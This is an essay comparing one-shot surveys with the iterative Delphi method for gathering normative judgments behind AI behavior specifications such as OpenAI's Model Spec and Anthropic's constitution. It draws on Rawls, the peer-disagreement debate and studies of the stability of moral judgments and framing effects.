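# Asking once or asking in rounds: how to gather the normative judgments behind AI behavior specifications

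## What are the two ways of asking, and what are they used for?

A model behavior specification is a document that states how an AI model should respond to users' requests, what it should refuse, and whose instructions it should follow when two of them conflict. AI companies write these documents and train their models to follow them. Some companies also ask outsiders, whether members of the public or specialists, what the documents should contain. They can ask each person once and count the answers, or they can ask the same people several times and show them between rounds how the others answered. The best-known procedure of the second kind is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for the US Air Force in the 1950s. Asking in rounds takes extra time and money, which is justified if the later answers are better judgments than the first ones.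 It does harm if people have only moved toward the majority view, or if those who disagreed have stopped replying.

### What a specification settles

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published the first version of its behavior specification, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduced an edition reorganized around five underlying values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may comment on the text or propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final wording. Dozens of people have written parts of it, mainly for human readers, who are supposed to be able to check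 the company's intentions and argue with them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution instead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is addressed primarily to Claude and lists several Claude models among its authors. It generally favors cultivating good judgment over imposing strict rules, though it includes a few hard constraints. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

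One rule illustrates the kind of decision that goes into such a text. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits models from helping with the "targeted manipulation of political views". Under this rule, a model can write a persuasive speech for Candidate X aimed at the electorate at large, but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use the money worries of British 18-to-25-year-olds to stir anti-government feeling. In a harder example, a 41-year-old father of two says that he leans toward Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should offer general arguments for the other candidate and neutral information on the subjects he raised, but no persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could obtain tailored persuasion by posing as its target. The rule has "root" authority, the highest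 of five levels, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

Some of the questions behind this rule are factual, such as whether a message written for one demographic group shifts more votes than a general one, and how often people would lie about who they are. Research could, in principle, answer these. But even if everyone accepted the same answers, they would still have to decide how much weight to give freedom of political expression against protecting voters from manipulation, whether the line between a broad and a targeted audience is the one that matters morally, and whether a user should be able to override the result. These are normative judgments, which are judgments about what should be done or what matters.

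OpenAI concedes that, at least where ethics and values are concerned, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It was responding to the suggestion that a sufficiently capable model could work out the right behavior from an instruction as short as "be helpful and safe". Anthropic has approached political caution differently from OpenAI, though the two companies were looking at much the same facts. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's standing instructions told it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, refrain from persuasive rhetoric, and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that the people who hold it would take the speaker for one of their own. These instructions need not contradict OpenAI's rule, since they seem mostly to concern how the model speaks in its own voice.

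Company staff made all of these choices, with some help from the public. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit public input for several changes made in September 2025, and Anthropic had earlier trained a model on a constitution that members of the public helped write.

### Asking once

In a one-shot survey, each person answers once and never sees anyone else's answers. The rest of the format can vary. The organizers may draw a random sample, so that the result describes a whole population, or pick specialists. They may ask for reasons as well as ratings, and they may hand out a briefing before the first question.

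That isolation is the main attraction of the format, because respondents can't defer to a majority view they haven't seen. But a respondent who overlooked an argument never hears it from someone who thought of it, and the organizers can't find out whether it would have changed her mind.

In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) compare how intensive care medicine uses the two ways of asking. Doctors run surveys to learn what practitioners think, and use Delphi when the evidence is thin but someone must still define a syndrome or recommend a treatment. Nasa and colleagues argue that Delphi is a different instrument, not just a survey with more rounds. They write that a Delphi questionnaire is "explicitly designed to generate agreement, not merely to measure preexisting opinion". Delphi results also carry more weight than survey findings, because a panel's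 consensus becomes a recommendation rather than a description of opinion. The choice of panelists therefore matters a great deal, and organizers rarely choose them at random.

This is a fair picture of much medical practice. It fits the early history of Delphi less well.

### Delphi, step by step

*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) starts from three problems with committees. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, and studies had found no significant correlation between that influence and competence in the problem. Irrelevant talk obscures the relevant material. Group pressure pushes members to compromise. Each of the three defining features of RAND's Delphi method remedies one of these problems.

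Anonymity reduces the influence of a dominant talker. Panelists answer privately, usually on a written questionnaire, and the rest of the group sees their opinions without names. Controlled feedback reduces irrelevant talk because all communication runs through the organizers, who summarize it between rounds. The third feature is a statistical group answer. The organizers report the median answer as the group's view and do not press for a common position. Dalkey considered it normal for opinions to still differ in the final round.

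In a typical exercise of the time, the organizers asked each panelist for a number, such as the year by which some technology would exist. They calculated the median and the interquartile range (the range containing the middle half of the answers), sent both to everybody, and invited revisions. In the following rounds, they asked panelists whose answers were far from the median, for instance outside that range, to justify them. They circulated summaries of the justifications, collected and circulated counterarguments, and then asked for new estimates.

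The organizers have considerable power in this arrangement because they decide which arguments the panelists see and how those arguments are worded. In *The Delphi Method*, a collection that became a standard reference, Linstone and Turoff (1975) write that common reasons for a Delphi to fail include organizers imposing their own preconceptions on the panel and summarizing its answers badly.

### From bomb targets to policy

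In the first Delphi study, RAND asked experts to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose the best American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The stated aim was the "most reliable consensus" of expert opinion, so Delphi was meant to produce agreement from the start, though Dalkey also tolerated a spread of answers. A 1964 RAND forecasting study, on subjects from population control to space progress, introduced the method to readers outside the defense world. Ten years later, Linstone and Turoff thought the number of Delphi studies might have reached a thousand. The uses varied so much by then that they declined to give a strict definition. They described Delphi as a method of structuring group communication, with some feedback, some chance to revise, and some anonymity.

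Murray Turoff's variant, the policy Delphi, dates from 1969 and reverses the original purpose by seeking "the strongest possible opposing views" on how to resolve an issue. Turoff reasoned that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". An analyst can estimate what an option would lead to, but if the estimate settled the matter for everyone concerned, it would no longer be a policy issue. He also assumed that decision-makers want to see all the options with the evidence for each, rather than have a group decide for them. Some sponsors even ask for a design that inhibits consensus.

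A policy Delphi usually has ten to fifty participants. They formulate the issue, list the options, take first positions, explain their disagreements, evaluate one another's explanations, and then rate the options again. This takes five rounds in principle, but most organizers use three or four. Turoff had participants rate desirability and feasibility separately, and he removed the neutral point from the scales because neutral answers add little information to a policy debate. He had seen some panels move from disagreement to agreement, and others move from agreement to disagreement as people discovered that an issue was less simple than they had thought. He did not consider the second outcome a failure.

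The rule on political persuasion looks much more like one of Turoff's policy issues than like a forecast. A specialist in campaigning knows things about it that others do not, but nobody can work out from that knowledge how to weigh voters' freedom against the need to protect them. A developer who uses the Delphi procedure therefore has to decide which of its purposes to adopt.

### A panel of ten

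Suppose that a developer asks ten people about a single clause: when a user requests it, the model should write persuasive political content for a broad audience. (This is only the permissive half of OpenAI's rule. Turoff advised against putting compound statements to a vote, and a person can easily accept one half of that rule and reject the other.) Each panelist rates the clause from 1, leave it out, to 9, essential. The ratings are:

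3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9

Before collecting the ratings, the developer in this invented case set a consensus rule, the threshold at which an item counts as agreed. At least 70% of the panel must rate the clause 7 to 9, and fewer than 15% may rate it 1 to 3. Eight of the ten panelists rated it 7 or higher, which meets the first condition, but the clause fails the second because the other two, 20% of the panel, rated it 3.

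The clause fails despite a mean rating of 7.1 and a median of 8. The second part of the rule stops a large majority from passing a clause over the objections of a sizable minority, and on a panel this small two people are enough to block it. If the disagreement lasted several rounds, Nasa and colleagues would count it as a finding, since they read persistent disagreement among experts as a sign of real uncertainty and want researchers to report it as carefully as agreement. The single scale does hide a possible difference between the two dissenters that Turoff's separate ratings would have shown. One may think it wrong for a model to write political persuasion at all, while the other may doubt that it can tell a broad audience from a narrow one.

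The choice of summary also affects what the panel sees. If the developer reports the median and the interquartile range, as RAND did, the panel sees a median of 8 and a range from 7 to 9, but not the two low ratings. A histogram would show those two ratings and the gap between 3 and 7. Under the procedure Dalkey described, only the two panelists who gave the low ratings would have to justify their answers.

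The first round of a Delphi is, in effect, a one-shot survey, so at this point the developer has only what such a survey of the same ten people would have supplied. The case for continuing depends entirely on what the later rounds add.

### What "iteration" bundles together

Several things can happen to a panelist between her first and second ratings. Reports on Delphi studies tend to call them all "iteration", but organizers can provide each one without the others.

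| Ingredient | What reaches a panelist who gave the clause a 3 | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering again | The same question and nothing new (a retest) | Her first answer against her second, with no feedback in between |
| Seeing numbers | The median, mean or histogram of the panel's ratings (statistical feedback) | People who see the numbers against people who only answer again |
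| Seeing reasons | The arguments of other panelists, for example that small campaigns cannot afford speechwriters (reasons feedback) | People who read the arguments without the numbers against people who only answer again |
| Receiving facts | A briefing from the organizers, for example on how far written messages shift votes | People who get the briefing against people who do not |
| Discussion | A live exchange in which she can ask, answer and interrupt | People who talk against people who read the same arguments |

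The boundaries are somewhat blurred. A panelist may include a fact in her written reasons, which then reaches the others as reasons feedback. A strict Delphi has no discussion, because its inventors wanted to avoid committee meetings, but some organizers add a meeting to settle the items still in dispute. A briefing can also come at the start of a one-shot survey, so it doesn't require a second round.

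Dalkey named three causes that were "clearly at work" when a panel's answers converged: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and the transfer of information. He admitted that RAND could not yet tell how much each contributed. In one RAND exercise, people who answered a second time without feedback converged about as much as those who received it. The causes also don't match the ingredients one to one. A dissenter who learns that the median is 8 may move toward it because she thinks she has missed something or because she dislikes standing alone, and researchers can't tell which from her new answer alone.

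Evidence about iteration therefore has to be sorted by ingredient before it can guide a choice between one round and several. If panelists saw the median, read one another's arguments and received a briefing between the same two rounds, a change in their ratings shows that the combination had an effect, but not which part caused it. If the briefing caused the whole change, a one-shot survey with the same briefing would have worked as well.

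## What would make one normative judgment better than another?

A panel that predicts when a technology will arrive can eventually compare its estimates with the real date. If the second-round estimates were closer than the first-round ones, the second round helped. The clause that lets a model write persuasive political content for a broad audience cannot be checked this way, because even an exact count of the votes the content changed would not settle whether the clause was right. Whether extra rounds improve such a judgment therefore depends on what "improve" means. There are several possible standards, and a judgment can do well by one but badly by another.

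### Truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, there may be a fact about whether the clause is a good rule, and a panelist who moves from 3 to 8 has moved toward that fact or away from it. But nobody can look the fact up and score the panel against it, so a developer who adopts truth as the standard still needs some other sign that a judgment is likely to be true.

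The American philosopher John Rawls thought ethics could proceed without settling whether moral facts exist. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he argued that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules. Moral realists and people who doubt that there are moral facts can use the same measurements, because realists can treat the standards below as signs of truth and doubters can treat them as all that "better" means.

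### Considered judgments

Rawls's method starts with people who are fit to judge. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the relevant facts, be willing to reconsider, and be able to imagine what other people's interests mean to those people. From their verdicts he kept only the "considered judgments", which meet seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
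2. She does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and not a hypothetical.
4. She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. She feels certain of her verdict.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. She did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

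The last condition prevents a circle, because Rawls wanted to test principles against these judgments.

Several of the conditions are easy to apply to the political-content clause. A consultant who writes speeches for a living has a stake in it, and so does a councillor whose opponent plans to use the model. A panelist who rates the clause without a briefing and without hearing from the other side has not made a considered judgment in Rawls's sense. The third condition is harder to apply, because the clause is a general rule and Rawls wanted verdicts on particular disputes. A developer who followed him would show the panel real requests, ask what the model should have done with each, and work out the rule afterward.

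Being informed is the least controversial item on the list. Rawls argues that without the facts, a person could reach a just decision only by chance. The objection is that someone has to choose which facts panelists see. A briefing that opens with a foreign influence campaign will prepare them differently from one that opens with a school-board candidate who can't afford a speechwriter. The usual remedy is to let each side supply material and challenge the other's, which reduces the organizers' influence but doesn't remove it.

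Requiring one person's judgments to be stable is reasonable enough. If a panelist rates the clause 3 on Monday and 7 on Thursday, having learned nothing in between, neither rating is good evidence of her values. But a stable rating can still be mistaken, and good arguments ought to change people's minds, so stability works better for ruling judgments out than for approving them. Rawls also required stability across judges. If a third of the competent judges decided one way, a third the other way, and the rest could not say, he would count none of their verdicts as considered judgments. That makes sense for a philosopher collecting secure starting points, but a developer mostly needs help with clauses that competent people dispute, and Rawls's 1951 test could exclude every judgment about those.

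His later version was looser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, by 1971 he asked mainly that a person have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He still allowed hesitant judgments to be discarded, and critics have objected to that. Someone with far-right commitments may feel only a hesitant pull toward equality, and discarding it removes what might have corrected the rest of their views.

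### Reflective equilibrium

A rating can also clash with the panelist's other beliefs. Suppose she gives the clause a 3 because she thinks no machine should help sway voters, yet sees nothing wrong with a model helping a nurses' union write a leaflet for higher health spending, which also sways voters. She can withdraw her approval of the leaflet, raise her rating of the clause, or find a difference between the two that she is willing to apply to other cases.

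Rawls called the end point of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after she has revised both. In the narrow version, she looks for principles that match her existing judgments and corrects only a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for each, and findings from fields such as psychology, and she may end up rejecting any of her judgments. Nobody could complete the wide version, because it requires considering every relevant argument, so Rawls settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar ones.

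Critics, including Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare, suspected that the judgments going into this process might be prejudices, in which case the process would only make them consistent. Brandt saw no reason to think that moral beliefs are more credible when people hold them more strongly. For example, a panelist who dislikes the party most likely to use the model could settle on principles that condemn that party's campaigning and excuse her own side's, without feeling any tension.

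This objection succeeds against the narrow version. Defenders of the wide version reply that it would force her to consider the evidence on partisan bias and the principle that a rule should not depend on who benefits. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* makes this reply and includes other people's beliefs among the things that clear a person's judgments of prejudice. Peter Singer found this too convenient and called a method that absorbs every criticism "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon conceded most of the charge but answered that the method still forbids leaving out any class of judgments or declaring one justified in advance.

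Scanlon's answer saves the method in principle, but it leaves open where the challenge to a prejudice will come from. In a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. A person who reflects alone may never notice what is distorting her judgment. She is more likely to meet a serious challenge if someone who gave the clause a 9 explains why. This is an argument for giving panelists one another's reasons, but not for showing them the median rating.

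### Later endorsement and fair procedure

If a panelist changes her rating from 3 to 7 in the second round, the developer can ask her privately two months later whether she still thinks 7 is right. This gives panelists who only went along with the group a chance to change back, while those who learned something will presumably keep their new rating.

It isn't obvious, though, why a person's later judgment should override her earlier one. She may have grown used to her answer, or may want to seem consistent. The philosopher David Copp also objected to reflective equilibrium on the grounds that a person can move from one equilibrium to another while the facts stay the same. When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon suggests going back over the steps that led each of them there and asking whether each step was a good one. A developer can check one person's two ratings in the same way,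 by asking what changed her mind and whether she still accepts it as a reason.

Procedural fairness is a different kind of standard. It bears on whether people who opposed a result have reason to accept it, and reveals little about whether any one panelist judged well. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, quote Joshua Cohen's classic formula that an outcome is legitimate if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Even a scrupulously fair panel can adopt a foolish clause. Rules of debate that look neutral can also favor some speakers, as Iris Marion Young argued, because they reward the kind of argument that well-educated and well-off men are used to making and push personal stories aside. For example, if a man describes how his brother fell for tailored political messages, an organizer who condenses forty comments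 into five "reasons" may well drop the story. Still, organizers can check whether a procedure is fair before they know the result, and a developer owes at least that check to the millions of people who will be bound by its rule but never took part.

### Why agreement is not enough

Medical Delphi studies treat agreement as the goal, which has some merit. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls because his method rests on consensus judgments, and holds that moral argument must appeal to consensus at some point.

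But in the panel of ten, where eight people rated the clause 7 or higher and two rated it 3, support rises from 80% to 100% and the clause passes if the two get bored and stop replying. The clause also passes if they give in because they are tired of explaining themselves, or if the other eight persuade them. The final ratings could be identical in all three cases, but only persuasion gives anyone's judgment a chance to improve. Dryzek and Niemeyer argue more generally that the content of a consensus is hard to evaluate without looking at the procedure that produced it. People also agree on a course of action for incompatible reasons, or because they fear what will happen without a deal.

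Rawls valued a different kind of agreement, which counts as evidence because nobody was trying to produce it. His judges reached the same verdict at different times and places. When testing principles, he hoped that "uncoerced opinion" would gradually converge after free criticism.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a more modest goal than consensus, which they call meta-consensus. People who reach it still disagree about what to do, but they agree about which disagreements are legitimate. It has three parts:

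- Normative meta-consensus is agreement that the disputed values are legitimate, without agreement on their ranking. Both camps on the political-content clause would accept that free campaigning and protection from manipulation each matter.
- Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement that the disputed factual beliefs are credible and relevant. They might accept that a reasonable person could think broad persuasion moves many votes, or hardly any.
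- Preference meta-consensus is agreement on the nature of the choice, meaning which options are acceptable and how they relate to one another. They might agree that the live options run from refusing all political persuasion, through broad audiences only, to tailored messages with a disclosure.

The third part has a mathematical benefit. If everyone can place the options on the same line, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favorite, the preferences are "single-peaked". Majority voting then can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and whoever sets the order of the votes loses most of the power to pick the winner.

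Their most striking example is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado, which brought together gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. Neither side converted the other, but they signed a statement that prevention methods must suit communities with a range of moral perspectives. They also agreed on a package with moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each side still objected to the part the other wanted.

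Meta-consensus can also be measured. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) describes a citizens' jury of twelve Australians who spent four days deciding what should happen to the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest. Before and after, the jurors sorted 42 statements about the road by how far they agreed with them and ranked five policies, from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no policy was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted closure and five did not. The most obvious way to order the policies was by how much access they allowed, and the number of jurors whose rankings were single-peaked on that ordering rose only from nine to ten. The larger change was that the jurors came to see the choice as between closing the road and everything else.

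The jurors' reasons had also changed, which a survey of their preferences alone would not have shown. Average support for the claim that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs fell from 1.40 to −0.80 on a scale from −4 to 4. The jurors came to doubt this leading environmental argument but still moved toward closure, because they now worried more that the road would open the forest to development.

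Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, turned the approach into a Deliberative Reason Index. They calculate how closely each pair of participants agrees on the considerations and, separately, on the options. The group scores well if the two figures are similar, so that people who think alike about the issue also want similar things done. The two dissenters on the panel of ten would lower the score if they gave their 3s for different reasons. The index rose in the vast majority of the 19 deliberative forums they studied.

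Neither idea protects against bad content. Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately exclude the substance of the outcome from their index, so a group of consistent bigots could score highly. Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that politicians can manufacture a meta-consensus with slogans, and that one reached too early could oblige campaigners against racism to treat racist values as legitimate. They respond by looking at how people reached the meta-consensus, which brings back the standard of fair procedure.

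### Should a dissenter move?

So far the case for a second round has depended on what panelists learn from one another's reasons, but in many Delphi studies they see little more than numbers. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether learning *that* others disagree, without learning why, is itself a reason to change one's mind. Conciliationists say it is, while defenders of "steadfast" views say it isn't.

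The standard example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Christensen thinks it obvious that both should now become less confident, and that each should give the two answers about equal credence. The reasoning behind this goes as follows:

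1. The two are peers: they have the same evidence and are equally good at this kind of question.
2. Since they disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.
3. Neither may use the disputed calculation itself to decide who made it.
4. Leaving that calculation aside, neither has more reason to suspect her friend than herself.
5. So each should move toward the other, and come close to splitting the difference.

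Most of the dispute is over the third step. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the conclusion as the "equal weight view" and argues that denying it leads to an absurdity, because a person could then come to think herself the better judge merely by counting each disagreement as her friend's error. The rule doesn't apply to obviously absurd answers. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would let the other diner keep her own answer, because she has made a common-sense check that is far more reliable than mental arithmetic and her friend apparently hasn't.

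Thomas Kelly objects that the two friends are not in the same position if one of them added correctly. In an earlier paper that Christensen quotes, he held that disagreement threatens a belief only if the people who disagree have good reasons that the believer failed to appreciate. Christensen answers with a diner who gets $43 while seventeen arithmetic whizzes all get $45. He says it would be grossly irrational for the diner to remain just as confident, even if $43 happened to be right. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) gives disagreement some weight, arguing that a person should respond to her total evidence, which includes the original considerations as well as the spread of opinion. He objects that the equal weight view considers only the spread, and so lets people with badly founded beliefs become reasonable by averaging them. *From Independence to Conciliationism: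 An Obituary* also criticizes the view, and Justin (2025) has since defended it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

Christensen seems to have the stronger argument about arithmetic. The first two steps are less secure when applied to the political-content clause. The friends know they are peers because they have a record of right and wrong answers, and nobody has such a record for value judgments. According to McGlynn (2007), Elga himself thinks that opponents in a dispute like the one over abortion will very rarely count each other as peers, however much they admire each other's intelligence and education. Delphi makes it even harder for panelists to recognize their peers, because anonymity hides most of the information they would need.

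Two careful people may also disagree without either having made a mistake, because they weigh voters' freedom and voters' protection differently. Christensen offers something of a reply with the case of two doctors who weigh the same evidence differently and reach opposite diagnoses. If one of them admits that her colleague's weighting is just as reasonable, she can hardly justify prescribing an excruciating treatment based on her own. A panelist helping to write a rule for millions of users is in a somewhat similar position. But if the developer wants to know how people's values differ, it needs the panelist's own weighting, which she withholds if she reports a compromise instead.

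### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the conciliationists are right about the clause too. Say it has a correct answer, each of the ten panelists has a 60% chance of finding it, and they judge independently. Starting from even odds, each verdict multiplies the odds in its own direction by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Eight verdicts for the clause and two against leave a net six in favor:

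1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

A dissenter who sees only these numbers, and counts her own verdict like anyone else's, has a good reason to change her mind.

If the eight supporters all took their view from the same newspaper column, together they carry the weight of one verdict against two, and the probability falls to 40%. The dissenter should then keep her view, but the histogram on her screen looks the same in both cases. Elga's rule, as *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes it, allows for the difference because it requires people to consider whatever they have learned about how each side evaluated the claim, though a Delphi panelist usually learns nothing about that.

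A further round makes things worse. Suppose the eight are again independent, and both dissenters now change their minds, so the next summary shows ten out of ten in favor. Anyone who reads this as ten independent verdicts will calculate odds of 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, or 98%. But the two dissenters switched because of the other eight, without adding any new assessment of the clause, so the correct figure is still 92%.

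The same error can happen gradually. A dissenter at 3 sees a median of 8 and moves halfway, to 5.5. The next two summaries show the same median, and she moves halfway each time, first to 6.75 and then to about 7.4. If moving halfway was the right response to her colleagues' opinions, her first move was enough. If both dissenters do this, the clause passes the developer's consensus rule after one step, because nobody is left at 3 or below. After three steps, the developer can report unanimous support.

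The calculation changes if panelists also read one another's arguments between rounds. Someone who still gives the clause an 8 after reading the best case against it has provided new evidence, because her first rating didn't take that case into account. It takes experiments to find out how often people respond to the arguments and how often merely to the majority.

### What organizers can measure

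Truth is missing from the table because no instrument detects it.

| Standard | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Being informed | A short test of the relevant facts, and of whether the panelist can state the other side's main argument |
| Stability | The same question again after an interval, with no feedback |
| Coherence | The rating of a clause compared with verdicts on particular requests that it covers |
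| Later endorsement | A private follow-up weeks later, asking about the revised rating and the reason for it |
| Fair procedure | Records of who was invited, who stopped replying, and whose arguments reached the panel |
| Meta-consensus | The share of the panel that accepts the opposing values as legitimate, and the share with single-peaked rankings |
| Match between reasons and preferences | The Deliberative Reason Index, before and after |

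## How much do wording and chance affect an answer?

A developer who surveys people once has to assume that their answers would be much the same next week, or if the question were worded differently. Psychologists have tested both assumptions on moral judgments and found that answers are fairly stable on easy questions but not on close calls. Delphi panels also answer questionnaires, so they face the same problems in every round.

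### The same question, days later

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make the repetition harder to notice. They designed three of these pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide opinion. In the larger of their two studies, which OpenAI helped fund, the 52 people in the analysis gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the obvious pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

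These percentages slightly overstate how consistent the participants were. Someone who picks Patient A in eight sessions out of ten counts as 80% stable, yet two of her ten answers drawn at random would differ 36% of the time.

People wavered most when the decision was close. The researchers estimated from each person's answers how much weight she gave to years of life gained, time on the waiting list and so on, and counted a decision as close when the two patients came out about equal on those weights. Some people may have been indifferent between the two, in which case picking A one day and B the next is not inconsistent. The wavering doesn't seem to come from carelessness, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the pairs), and when asked in a window to confirm a choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time.

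The close calls are also the most informative, because they show where a person draws the line. A developer who discarded every unstable answer would keep the verdicts that were obvious without asking. Boerstler and colleagues think asking once is good enough when people have clear preferences or little is at stake, but they would not use surveys that never check whether answers change to set policy on grave matters.

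Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used a rating scale, which is closer to what Delphi panelists fill in. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate on a seven-point scale whether a character should kill one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, then asked them again six to eight days later. On the average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

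Changes like these would be welcome if people had thought the matter over in the meantime. To find out, the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. The odds of changing a rating in that round were about three times as high for people who had already changed it between the first two. If they had changed it for a good reason, they should mostly have kept the new rating. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people made about a sixth of the changes. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* notes that people are often wrong about why they changed their minds, so reasons may have played a somewhat larger part than these figures suggest.

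Answers to general moral statements are not obviously steadier than answers to trolley-style dilemmas, though the statements look more like clauses in a specification and so seem a more natural basis for predicting how people would rate one. Two earlier studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with such statements, found correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 between first and second answers, depending on the study and the topic. The correlation for the dilemmas was 0.66. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren directly compared dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures.

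### The same question in other words

Random changes in people's answers partly cancel out in a large sample, since some people drift up while others drift down. But everyone reads the same wording, so asking 10,000 people a slanted question gives a very precise estimate that is still biased by the wording.

The best-known example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem from 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% of people chose the certain program. When the experimenters instead said that 400 people would die under the same program, only 22% chose it.

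*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind, in which 49,564 people judged moral cases described in terms of either good or bad outcomes. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the wording moved the average judgment by 0.50 standard deviations. That figure is probably too high, because small studies with weak effects were scarcer than expected and many results only just reached statistical significance. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the effect to 0.22, which counts as small. The effect was not significantly weaker when no lives were at stake.

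A small effect can decide whether a clause passes. Suppose that 65% of a population would approve the political-content clause in one wording, and that underlying attitudes follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.22 standard deviations would raise approval to about 73%, enough to clear a 70% threshold. A shift of the uncorrected size would raise it to 81%. Nobody knows whether the wording of a clause matters as much as "saved" and "die" do, but a developer with a result of 73% should not be confident that the clause would still pass if reworded.

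Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, is more optimistic. In one experiment she reviews, people read two versions of a story in which a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling, one with a stranger as the buyer and one with a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% judged the lie to the friend worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this 22-point gap, she infers a 78% chance that a given person would have reached the same verdict in either order. This figure averages about 80% across the studies she reviews, which she thinks is high enough to justify some initial trust in moral intuitions.

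McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between two groups can't be turned into a probability for an individual. They are right, because the 22 points are only the net difference. Perhaps 22% of people would switch, all in the same direction. The totals would also be the same if 34% judged the lie to a friend worse only in the first order and 12% only in the second, and then 46% would switch. So at most 78% of people are unaffected, and the true share could be lower. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore showed the same people both versions for four types of framing. They concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger.

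Demaree-Cotton's better argument is that strongly held attitudes resist framing, and that people's attitudes are weakest in puzzle cases. This is more reassuring about abortion or torture than about behavior specifications, because most people have never considered whether a model should write a speech for a candidate. We also can't dismiss framing effects along with the once-famous findings that subtle cues such as a bad smell alter moral judgments. Knobe (2025) sums up the current view in the title *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*.

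### Who writes the items in a Delphi

In most Delphi studies, a small steering group writes the statements that the panel rates. Nasa and colleagues warn that ambiguous or leading statements can produce apparent agreement and hide uncertainty. A steering group could word the political-content clause as "the model should help people make their case to fellow voters" or as "the model should produce political persuasion on request". Both versions would permit much the same speeches and leaflets, but a panel would probably rate them differently.

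The steering group also influences the result by choosing what goes on the list. Traditionally, the panel in a Delphi supplies the items by answering an open question in the first round. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, reviewed 15 Delphi studies that had chosen the outcomes doctors should measure in clinical trials, and found that most had skipped this step. Researchers dominated the panels, and patients seldom took part. The reviewers thought the ready-made lists might have favored outcomes that suited researchers, but they could not tell whether this had happened.

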